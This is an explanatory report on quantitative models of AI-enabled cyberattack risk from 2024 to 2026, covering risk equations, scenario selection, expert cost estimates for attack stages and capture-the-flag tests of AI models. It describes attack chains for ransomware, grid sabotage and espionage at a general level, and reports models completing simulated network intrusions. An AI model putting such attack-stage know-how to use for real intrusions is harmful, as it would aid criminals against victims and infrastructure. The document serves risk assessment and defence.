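# Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattack risk, 2024 to 2026

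## What these models calculate and why they were built

Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattack risk estimate how much damage cyberattacks do in a year, and how much that damage changes when attackers have help from an AI model of a specified ability. The change is called the uplift, and it is measured against a baseline in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Most of the models measure harm in US dollars. The main ones come from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management; Google DeepMind; the University of California, Berkeley; and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit.

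These models were built to estimate how much more damage follows when AI models solve more hacking tasks, which capability tests do not measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 on Cybench, a widely used set of 40 hacking exercises. By July 2026 scores had reached about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). These scores do not show how much damage rose, if at all, because a newly solved task may match a stage of an attack that criminals already managed easily or one that used to stop them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that few published models explain how such capabilities would lead to harm.

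### If-then thresholds

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Usually, if tests show that a model has a certain capability, the company applies certain safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, for instance, covers a model that can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" and gives no figure. Anthropic had listed cyber operations as a concern without setting a threshold, and Anterola and colleagues report that it dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

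*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that thresholds are defined by "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to attackers, and that each company must judge for itself what these words mean. Some frameworks do contain numbers, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. Meta's framework refers to vulnerabilities that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and an early OpenAI draft from 2023 proposed a doubling of operators' productivity. These three thresholds measure attackers' effort rather than victims' losses. xAI's definition of catastrophic misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is closer to a measure of losses.

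Murray and colleagues argue that if-then rules have two problems. First, nobody measures the risk itself, so a company that adds safeguards when a model crosses the threshold cannot tell how much they reduce the danger or whether that is enough. Second, the rules take capabilities one at a time. A model that writes convincing messages and a model that finds software flaws might each fall below its threshold, while a model that does both could help an attacker all the way from first contact to theft. The rules also leave out who the attackers are, which victims they choose and how well those victims defend themselves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score should be one input to a risk model and cannot replace its output.

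Other industries set their limits in units of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They want AI developers to be able to make similar statements, such as 90% confidence that a model above a given test score would add more than $1 billion to expected annual damage.

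The Frontier Model Forum grants that risk thresholds are the most direct, but finds them hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Capabilities are easier to measure. SaferAI's researchers think a rough estimate of risk is still worth more than a better measurement of capabilities, mainly because publishing a number lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Even so, they advise against using the exact figures from their first nine models for decisions.

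### The risk equation

The models differ in detail, but most of those that produce a dollar figure use some version of one multiplication:

*expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success*

The calculation comes from safety engineering, where its general form has three terms: how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. SaferAI splits the first term in two because AI might attract new attackers or let existing ones attack more often.

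Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 criminals each attack 10 small firms a year, that 5% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and an expected annual loss of $10 million. If AI raises each of these four factors by a fifth, to 120 criminals, 12 attempts each, a 6% chance of success and $240,000 of damage, the expected loss more than doubles to $20.7 million, though none of the four changes would look alarming alone. If each factor rose by half, the loss would be about five times the original $10 million.

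The probability of success is also a product of the chances at each stage, since an attack usually has several stages and the attacker must get through all of them. With five stages and an 80% chance at each, about 33% of attempts succeed. If the chance at each stage rises to 90%, about 59% succeed.

The equation's factors can move in opposite directions. If AI brings in many novices, the number of actors rises, but their average chance of success may well fall. Very different risks can also have the same expected loss, because it is an average over many years. Two hundred thefts of $1 million every year have an expected annual loss of $200 million, and so does a $10 billion disaster that happens once in fifty years on average. A government would prepare for these differently, so several of the models also give ranges, or the probability that damage exceeds some amount.

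### Attack chains, attackers and networks

An attack chain is the sequence of stages in a cyberattack, from gathering information about the victim to the final harm. Many researchers name the stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. It has 14 tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as initial access (getting into the victim's system) or exfiltration (getting data out). Under each tactic it lists techniques, the methods attackers use. Real attacks can skip tactics, repeat them or take them in a different order. Google DeepMind's researchers use a shorter scheme, the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

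The research institute RAND has a five-level scale for cyber operations, from OC1, the attempts of amateurs, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND devised the scale to describe operations against AI companies to steal their models. SaferAI applies it to attackers on all kinds of victims, and treats an OC3 actor as one who can carry out operations up to OC3 but none above it.

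Evidence about AI comes largely from capture-the-flag tests, in which a person or AI model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. A computer can check whether each attempt retrieved the flag, so it can score thousands of attempts without a human judge. But the tests differ from real crime, where attackers have no guarantee that a flaw exists.

A Bayesian network combines these pieces. It is a diagram in which arrows link variables, and the probabilities of each variable depend only on the variables whose arrows point to it. For example, arrows might run from the hardest test task an AI model can solve to the chance of initial access, the number of attackers or the damage per attack. If the model solves a harder task, every estimate that depends on that variable changes too. Because the estimates are uncertain, modellers enter ranges rather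 than single numbers. A computer then draws values from the ranges many thousands of times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

### The precursors of 2024

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out most of the parts of a quantitative risk model but declined to put numbers on them. A safety case, long used in nuclear and railway engineering, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs is an inability argument: the AI model cannot do serious harm because it lacks the skill.

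The argument begins with risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a method of harm and a target. The worked example is a technical non-expert who uses AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Developers should test the easiest of these scenarios first, because an AI model that cannot help with the simplest harmful attack is unlikely to help with harder ones. The next step is a set of capture-the-flag tasks that stand in for the real activity, with pass marks that correspond to different levels of human skill. The case succeeds if the AI model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and if the evaluators can show that they tried hard enough to bring out everything the model could do.

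Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard because, they wrote, a numerical risk threshold would suggest a rigour that the field did not yet have. They also named the gaps that later researchers set out to fill. They suggested attaching probabilities to their claims, which were either true or false. Their idea of uplift covered only skill, and they asked for a framework that would also count larger and more frequent attacks.

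Several researchers have since tried using probabilities within safety cases, but overall certainty falls quickly as claims are added. If an argument rests on ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only about 60% certain. Inability arguments have a more basic problem, which is that they fail once a model gains the capability in question. In tests reported in 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. The developer of such a model has to estimate how much harm it might add, and a pass mark doesn't help with that estimate.

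A second precursor, *Electric grid cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024), focused on damage. It described how an AI-aided attack on the US power grid might cause more than $100 billion of harm, which Tomes judged highly improbable at the time. The work came out of a two-week research sprint, and Tomes called the conclusions tentative.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked experts which stages take up most of an attack's resources, and then how much AI reduces the resources those stages need. Also in 2025, a pilot by Murray and others linked Cybench scores to a single risk factor. SaferAI's nine models followed in December, and the Berkeley phishing network and GovAI's model of computer worms appeared in 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, still describes the field as founded on only a small number of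 publications.

Some smaller studies provide inputs that the larger models need. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the baseline cost of all cybercrime, including online fraud. It reviews 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and produces a new one by scaling up surveys of victims in Britain and the United States to the whole world. It estimates a total of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals and businesses each lose about $200 billion of that, and defence costs the other $100 billion.

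Their model of AI's effect only multiplies the baseline by the percentage by which AI increases cybercrime. A rise of 20% would add $100 billion a year, and a rise of 0.2% would add $1 billion. They leave estimating the percentage to others. They also warn that the data are too poor to reveal a gradual increase after it has happened. This weakens one of SaferAI's arguments for quantifying risk, that reviewers can compare a prediction with later losses. Such a comparison might catch a false forecast of a tenfold rise but would probably miss a false forecast of a 20% rise.

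Anterola and colleagues start from the same $500 billion and divide it among types of attack. For each type, they multiply the volume of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and then add up the differences. A further multiplier for how the developer releases the model is 1 for public access over the internet, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher when anyone can download the model. On their central figures, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added damage below $1 billion a year, which implies about $67 billion a year under public access.

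The dollar figures are illustrative, and the paper states that its authors chose the input values themselves. The $1 billion mark comes from a Californian law on single incidents, whereas the model's results are annual totals. The paper proposes that an AI model should trigger stronger safeguards once it can complete the 32-step network attack at all, a threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures.

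Most of these calculations treat the defender's behaviour as fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) instead models a game in which an attacker and a defender each decide how much to spend on AI. The attacker's spending makes breaches more likely in general and also weakens existing defences. Because stronger defences leave more to weaken, investment in defence gives the attacker a stronger reason to invest as well.

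GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* revisited Tomes's scenario in July 2026. Causing $100 billion in damage would require a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The report examines two routes to such a blackout and finds that the obstacle for attackers is coordinating many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, not any single technical skill. An AI model that enabled less skilled groups to do this would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere, so the report suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage would make more useful thresholds.

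Researchers often get the numbers for a risk model from a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss one another's reasons and estimate again. This can take months. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) investigates using language models as panel members, and compares their estimates with published test results and with two studies of human experts.

| Authors or work | Date | Scenarios | Method | Type of output |
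|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | November 2024 | Combinations of actor, method and target | Safety case with capture-the-flag tests | A claim of inability, true or false |
| Tomes | 2024 | Attack on the US power grid | Written threat model | Routes to over $100 billion of damage |
| Rodriguez and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | Representative attacks, from over 12,000 incidents | Expert estimates of cost by stage | Stages that AI makes cheaper |
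| Murray and others (pilot) | 2025 | One risk factor | Experts interpret Cybench scores | Estimates of that factor |
| Murray and colleagues (SaferAI) | December 2025 | Nine, from amateur phishing to state espionage | Bayesian networks, with estimates from experts and language models | Expected annual loss, with ranges |
| *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (UC Berkeley) | January 2026 | Phishing | Bayesian network | Probabilities for setting thresholds |
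| Lukosiute and colleagues (GovAI) | March 2026 | All cybercrime | Victim surveys and defence spending | Baseline annual damage |
| *The Adversarial Discount* | May 2026 | One attacker, one defender | Game theory | Effects of AI spending on breaches |
| Halstead and Righetti (GovAI) | July 2026 | Worms that destroy data | Risk model and expert survey | Expected annual damage; chance of a $10 billion attack |
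| GovAI (power grid) | July 2026 | $100 billion attack on the US grid | Analysis of two routes | Obstacles that attackers face |
| Anterola and colleagues | July 2026 | Attack types by level of attacker | Volume × success × harm × release multiplier | Added annual damage by type of release |

Even the dollar figures in different rows can't be added together. The ransomware losses in SaferAI's scenarios, for example, are already part of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime, so adding the two figures would count those losses twice.

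## How attack scenarios are chosen

A risk model can estimate losses only from the attacks it includes, and each attack takes a long time to model in detail. SaferAI modelled nine, so its results depend heavily on which nine it picked.

### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray and colleagues considered describing attacks by five features: the attacker, the target, the type of attack, the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences. They dropped intent because it follows from the attacker and the type of attack, and defences because they can be specified once the target is known.

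For attackers they used RAND's levels, OC1 to OC5. For targets they started from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors, and put sectors together if attackers would approach them in similar ways and for similar reasons. That left four groups:

- organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks, hospitals and IT companies
- organisations that interest foreign states, in defence, government and communications
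- industries that rely on control systems, such as energy, water and chemicals
- transport and emergency services

For types of attack they took a list from Google DeepMind and reworked it with cybersecurity experts.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations, which matches the product of five attacker levels, the 16 sectors on the American list and DeepMind's seven types of attack. With four groups of targets instead of 16 sectors, there would still be 140.

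To cut the number down, the researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past, such as ransomware against companies. They removed near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, whether by raising the chance of success, increasing the number of attacks or enabling attacks on better-defended victims. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds reviewed the list with them several times. These choices require judgement, so another team could apply the same filters and arrive at a different set of nine scenarios.

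| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Payment of a genuine invoice goes to the attacker's account |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools and similar organisations | Extortion: the attacker threatens to publish the data |
| Theft and sale of login details | OC2 | Firms with 50 to 250 employees | Clean-up costs, and later ransomware attacks by the buyers |
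| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Services fail for hours or days, sometimes with a ransom demand |
| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million | Stolen and locked data; ransom of about $100,000 |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Stolen and locked data; ransom of about $1 million |
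| Sabotage, small utility | OC4 | Regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | Tens of thousands of customers lose power |
| Sabotage, large utility | OC4 | Electricity company with 7 to 9 million customers | About one million customers lose power |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Theft of designs, source code and project plans |

Some of these harms are hard to measure in dollars. A blackout can cost lives, and the theft of missile designs harms a country's security as well as the contractor's business.

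### Small and large targets

In the small-firm ransomware scenario, the attackers are a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend. They are affiliates, who carry out attacks using ransomware from a larger operation, though they can also develop some tools themselves. Their victim has 75 to 250 employees and fairly basic defences. The gang gets in through a flaw in one of the firm's internet-facing applications, copies the firm's data and then encrypts it. It threatens both to leave the data locked and to publish it, a tactic known as double extortion. The gang seeks an average ransom of about $100,000. Groups such as LockBit have worked this way.

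The attackers in the large-utility scenario belong to one of the world's most capable cyber organisations and want to be able to shut down a large part of the American grid during a future international crisis. They enter the company's office network, move from there into the systems that control electricity distribution, and wait. When the crisis comes, they disconnect about 30 major substations at once, cutting power to about one million customers. The scenario assumes that they want to do billions of dollars of damage without provoking all-out retaliation.

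This second attack has weaker historical precedent than the ransomware attack. LockBit and similar gangs have carried out the whole ransomware sequence many times. For the utility attack, Murray and colleagues cite one operation as precedent for breaking in, another for moving from office computers to control systems, and a third for the sabotage. None of the operations they cite combined all three stages on this scale.

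The ransomware and utility scenarios come in pairs so that the researchers could test for what they call target uplift, in which AI enables attackers to move on to larger and better-defended victims. The attacker's level and general method stay the same within each pair, while the victim changes. The large firm is about one level higher than the small one on a standard scale of cybersecurity maturity, and the ransom is ten times as high. The large utility has roughly ten times as much at stake as the small one and somewhat stronger defences. If AI lowers the barrier, the number of attackers and successful attacks should rise noticeably among the large targets, an effect that would not appear in a model of small firms alone.

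The pairs are an indirect test, however, and gave mixed results. Each scenario has its own network and its own estimate of the number of attackers, so the calculation doesn't account for gangs moving from small firms to large ones. An expert who expects gangs to make this move would have to remember to lower the estimate for small firms and raise the one for large firms.

### Google DeepMind's basket

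In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) assemble a basket of typical cyberattacks and assess how much cheaper AI makes each one. Statistical offices measure inflation in a similar way, by pricing a basket of typical goods year after year. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues intend to update their basket as attackers change their methods.

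To choose attack scenarios, the researchers used a catalogue from Google's Threat Intelligence Group of more than 12,000 attempts to get AI's help with cyberattacks. Many of these attempts concern only a small part of an attack, such as looking up a target's staff, improving a malicious script or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. The researchers also used a database of major incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and detailed reconstructions of real breaches by Mandiant, Google's security company.

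They then selected types of attack by three criteria: how common they are, how much harm they do, and how much attackers are likely to gain from AI. Seven types made it into the basket:

- phishing, in which messages trick people into giving attackers access
- malware, including ransomware and worms
- denial of service, which makes a website or network unavailable
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
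- SQL injection, which exploits the way a website passes requests to its database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about

This approach is strong because it starts from what attackers have actually tried to do with AI, but the evidence is lopsided. Google's analysis of AI misuse covers how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used its own Gemini models. It can't show what attackers do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers, and it misses groups that Google has not identified.

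Murray and colleagues object instead that several of the seven types are single steps in an attack. A phishing email does no damage by itself. It might lead to a diverted invoice payment, a ransomware attack or the theft of military secrets, and the losses from these differ enormously. SaferAI's equation requires a figure for damage per success, and nobody can give one for phishing in general. SaferAI's scenarios therefore run from the first contact with the victim to the final loss, and its phishing scenario specifies that the criminal diverts an invoice payment.

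The seven types also overlap. Rodriguez and colleagues list a 2024 ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot as an example of phishing, although ransomware belongs to their malware category. Adding up losses by category could therefore count such an attack twice.

The objection matters less for DeepMind's own purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues map each type of attack onto a chain of seven stages and look for the stages that AI could make cheaper. They do not estimate annual losses, and they can find these stages without knowing what the attacker gains. UC Berkeley's researchers also chose phishing as the subject of their network.

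SaferAI does not entirely avoid the problem either. In its scenario about stolen login details, the criminal steals the details and puts them up for sale, but much of the harm comes later, when somebody buys and uses them. The modellers had to assume how often that happens, and they counted only ransomware attacks by the buyers, although stolen logins have many other uses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario does not fit their idea of dividing risk into separate parts, and suggest linking it to one of the ransomware models in future.

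### What the selection leaves out

According to Murray and colleagues, a set of risk models can help someone decide whether to release an AI model only if it represents a large enough share of the possible attacks. Their nine scenarios are far from covering all cyber risk. The researchers repeatedly narrowed the scenarios to make their estimates more accurate, and they say full coverage would require many more models.

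The nine scenarios leave some gaps. Neither ransomware scenario covers a company with revenue of $100 million, which is too big for the small-firm scenario and too small for the large-firm one. They also leave out a gang that breaks into a small firm with a bought password rather than through a flaw in an application. Transport and emergency services form one of SaferAI's four groups of targets, but none of the nine scenarios involves them. All the victims are organisations, whereas Lukosiute and colleagues attribute about $200 billion of cybercrime's $500 billion annual cost to losses by individuals.

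Dividing SaferAI's total by that $500 billion would not give the share of risk covered, because the two figures do not measure the same things. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a summary of the $500 billion estimate, the estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and harm to national security, which are the main harms in SaferAI's espionage scenario.

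Even the change in overall risk is hard to estimate from nine scenarios. When SaferAI asked experts about ransomware against small firms, some argued that AI could increase the number of attackers without creating any new criminals, because existing gangs might switch to small firms. Part of the increase would then be offset by a fall in some other kind of attack, which the results would miss if nobody had modelled that kind.

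Filtering for expected uplift also biases the selection, because the researchers left out attacks in which they thought AI would make little difference. If the models then show that AI increases the risk in most of the nine scenarios, that is weak evidence about how many kinds of attack AI makes worse in general.

Favouring common attacks can also exclude rare disasters, which is a more serious problem. A $10 billion disaster that happens on average once in fifty years has the same expected annual loss as 200 thefts of $1 million every year, but there is about an 80% chance that ten years of records would contain no example of it. A researcher who picks scenarios by how often they have happened will choose the thefts and probably never consider the disaster.

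SaferAI's nine scenarios do not include computer worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves. Yet the experts whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed thought worms could cause tens of billions of dollars of damage a year if a certain AI capability became widely available. DeepMind's set includes worms, and its examples of malware include WannaCry and NotPetya, two very costly outbreaks from 2017. DeepMind's researchers used severity as a separate criterion, which is not among SaferAI's four filters.

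SaferAI's equation is also designed for attacks on one victim at a time. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warns that some attacks now hit many organisations at once, which is particularly dangerous for insurers because a single event can lead to many claims. Multiplying the number of attacks by the average damage per victim describes such an event poorly.

Wholly new attacks pose a different problem because they have no baseline. If ten groups now attempt an attack and experts expect AI to double that number, the estimate is 20. If no group attempts it today, doubling still gives zero, so the experts have to pick a figure with no record to start from. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. They regard estimating such a risk as a separate problem from estimating a change in an existing one, and say that attacks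 nobody has yet imagined would need yet another method.

Their methodology paper tells modellers to look for attacks that only AI would make possible, such as attempts on so many targets so quickly that once adequate defences fail. But the filters in the report on the nine models don't include novelty, and two of them, past prevalence and realism, make novel attacks less likely to be chosen.

Judgements about which scenarios are realistic can also go out of date. The researchers ruled out amateur attacks on infrastructure in 2025 because amateurs generally could not carry them out. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Claude Mythos Preview has since carried out multi-stage attacks on test networks, work that would take human professionals days. A test network is much easier to attack than a guarded power station, but an amateur with such a model can do things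 that amateurs in 2025 could not. A filter based on what amateurs could do then may remove the scenarios in which AI makes the most difference.

A more systematic search might catch some of what these filters miss. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a method by Anna Wisakanto and others in which assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible paths forwards from the system to harm and backwards from harm to the system. A search like this can find attacks that have no precedent. Murray and colleagues reply that the method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, and that it sorts risks into broad bands, whereas SaferAI wants a dollar estimate for each. The workshop paper lists as an open question how much of the full range of risks a set of models should cover.

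## Which attack stages cost most, and what happens if AI makes them cheap

AI will help attackers more with some parts of an attack than with others. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk is a cost collapse, a steep fall in the cost of stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare skills. For example, an expert can take months to find an unknown flaw in widely used software. The need for this kind of work has kept the most complex attacks largely in the hands of well-funded groups. If AI did most of it, more groups could carry out such attacks. Help with a stage that was already cheap and easy would change little, however well the AI performed.

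### A price index for attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues use their basket of attacks as a kind of inflation index to track these costs. An inflation index weights the change in each item's price by that item's share of household spending. If food makes up 20% of spending and food prices halve, the index falls by 10%. In their index, the priced items are the stages of each attack.

The researchers choose the attacks, look for the bottleneck stages in each, test AI models on tasks from those stages, and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model. A higher score means the model could do more to change the economics of attacks.

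The comparison with inflation is imperfect. Few stages of an attack have a market price, so experts have to supply the weights. Attackers can also switch methods, which an index with a fixed basket doesn't capture. When beef becomes expensive and shoppers switch to chicken, such an index overstates the rise in their cost of living. If AI makes one kind of attack much cheaper and criminals switch to it, the index understates how far their costs have fallen. Updating the basket can correct this error only after attackers have switched.

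### What 13 major attacks would cost to repeat

The researchers drew up a first list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's reconstructions of real breaches. For phishing, the list included gathering information about the victim and preparing the malicious file or link. For denial of service, it included generating enough traffic and getting past the victim's protections. Attackers who rely on unknown flaws have to find the flaw, exploit it reliably and keep it secret until they strike. The list had no numbers, so they then asked experts to estimate costs.

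They chose 13 attacks from 2010 onwards that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. Two hit physical infrastructure: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Three were destructive or ransomware attacks: WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. Four were espionage operations, and four were data breaches at large companies such as Equifax and Marriott. None was a denial-of-service attack, although that is one of the seven types in the basket.

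Ten of Google's offensive security experts each assessed two of the attacks. For every stage, they received a detailed description of what the attackers had done and achieved. They then estimated the days of work and direct expenses, such as hardware, that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. They gave these estimates as ranges and rated their own confidence. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the figures.

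Seven of the attacks had two assessors, who could revise their figures after reading each other's reasoning. The other six had one assessor each, and a second expert commented anonymously on the estimates.

Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day. They then calculated each stage's share of the attack's total cost and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck.

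| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the victim | 19.20% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools, such as malware | 35.94% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the victim | 8.30% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access or control | 9.82% | $19,300 | 4 |
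| Installation | Secures a lasting presence | 3.20% | $8,300 | 2 |
| Command and control | Sets up a channel for remote instructions | 6.40% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies, destroys or extorts | 17.60% | $525,000 | 5 |

Weaponization was the most common bottleneck and took the largest average share of the cost. On average, it cost the equivalent of about five months' work for one person, compared with about one month for reconnaissance. Bottlenecks were spread more evenly across stages in the data breaches than in the other attacks.

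The percentages are averages over all 13 attacks, including those in which the stage was not a bottleneck. They add up to about 100%, and four of them are below 10%, which could not happen if each average covered only attacks in which the stage took at least 10% of the cost. Weaponization's 36% therefore includes four attacks in which that stage was a small part of the cost.

One attack, SolarWinds, greatly raises the average cost of the final stage. In that operation, which came to light in 2020, spies hid malicious code in an update to network management software and used it to enter the systems of American government departments and companies. Without SolarWinds, the final stage's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its average share of an attack's cost falls from 17.6% to 11%. If both averages cover all 13 attacks, the final stage of SolarWinds must have cost about $6.6 million,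 or 13 years' work for one person, and made up about 97% of the operation's cost.

Averaging the percentages gives every attack the same weight. Adding up the dollars instead would give more weight to expensive attacks. The final stage would then rank first, with about 63% of the total cost, and weaponization second, with about 25%. So the ranking depends on the averaging method and on a single attack.

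The survey has other weaknesses. All ten experts worked for one company, and no attack had more than two assessors. The experts also assessed a route they knew had worked, whereas real attackers spend time on failed attempts. The sample consists of some of the most damaging attacks of the period, so it is weak evidence of how criminals spend their time in ordinary invoice fraud.

If every day of work costs the same, the high salary doesn't affect each stage's share of the total cost, but the assumed skill level does. A less skilled attacker might need ten times as long as a Google expert to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, but hardly any longer to look up a company's staff. For that attacker, weaponization would take a larger share than in the survey results.

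### What a saving on one stage does to the total

With these shares it is possible to calculate how much a saving on one stage reduces the cost of an attack:

*new cost = old cost × (1 − sum of each stage's share × its saving)*

In a hypothetical $1 million attack with the survey's average cost shares, weaponization accounts for about 36% of the cost. If AI cuts the cost of that stage by 90%, the total falls by about 32% (0.36 × 0.9), to roughly $677,000. If AI also cuts the cost of reconnaissance by 90%, the total falls to $504,000, about half the original.

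After that, most of the cost lies in stages that AI has not made cheaper. The final stage's share of the total rises from 18% to about 35%, and exploitation's share rises from 10% to nearly 20%. An AI model that cut the cost of weaponization by 99% rather than 90% would save only another $32,000. Even if weaponization and reconnaissance became free, the attack would still cost about $450,000. Amdahl's law describes the same pattern in computing, where making one part of a program faster speeds up the whole program only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

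By the same arithmetic, a defender who doubled the cost of delivery, perhaps with better email filtering, would have made this attack about 8% more expensive before AI. Once AI has cut the cost of the first two stages by 90%, the same measure makes the attack about 16% more expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging defences by how much cost they add for attackers who use AI.

An average across attacks can obscure a large fall in the cost of one kind. If weaponization accounts for 80% of an attack's cost, a 90% saving on it cuts the total by 72%. In the SolarWinds attack, all the stages before the last accounted for about 3% of the cost, so a 90% saving on both weaponization and reconnaissance would have cut the total by less than 3%.

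The formula also assumes that a saving on one stage leaves the others unchanged, but stages affect one another. Better research on the victim may make the message more convincing, so delivery takes fewer attempts. But cheap malware that security software easily detects may force the attacker to start again.

### Cheaper attacks and the number of attacks

Lower attack costs change the expected annual loss only if they attract more attackers, lead to more attempts, improve the chance of success or increase the damage, because cost itself is not a factor in the risk equation. Rodriguez and colleagues write only that lower costs would "potentially" affect how often attacks happen.

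Suppose a ransomware gang has $1 million a year to spend and each attack costs $100,000. If the cost falls to $50,000 and only money limits the gang, it can carry out 20 attacks a year instead of 10. But if it has only enough people to negotiate 10 ransoms, it may stay at 10 attacks and keep the $500,000 it saves as profit. It might also spend that money on attacking better-defended victims, which would increase the damage but not the number of attacks.

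Intelligence services probably respond even less to price. Repeating SolarWinds would cost about $7 million on the survey's figures, which is not much for access to government networks. The supply of trained staff, political caution and the fear of exposure are more likely to limit how many such operations a state attempts.

The number of attacks can also rise by more than the fall in cost would suggest. A group with $600,000 cannot carry out a $1 million attack, but it can if the cost falls to $504,000. If many groups have budgets in that range, halving the cost could do much more than double the number of attackers. The effect may be strongest where the barrier is skill. A gang in which nobody can write an exploit has to buy one or do without, and an AI model that can write one removes that barrier.

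Some attackers avoid the most expensive stage in other ways. WannaCry spread using an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. The people behind it did not have to discover the flaw, so AI that made discovery cheaper would not have saved them much.

### Fifty private challenges

To find out how much AI helps at the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs had not published the challenges, so models could not have learned the solutions in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. Others required it to avoid detection by security software or pursue a broader goal across a simulated network.

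The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time. For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools, and it could issue up to 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. The trivial challenges only checked that the model could follow instructions, and the hard ones were difficult even for experienced professionals.

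The results varied by skill:

| Skill | Solve rate | Implied number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Staying hidden | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

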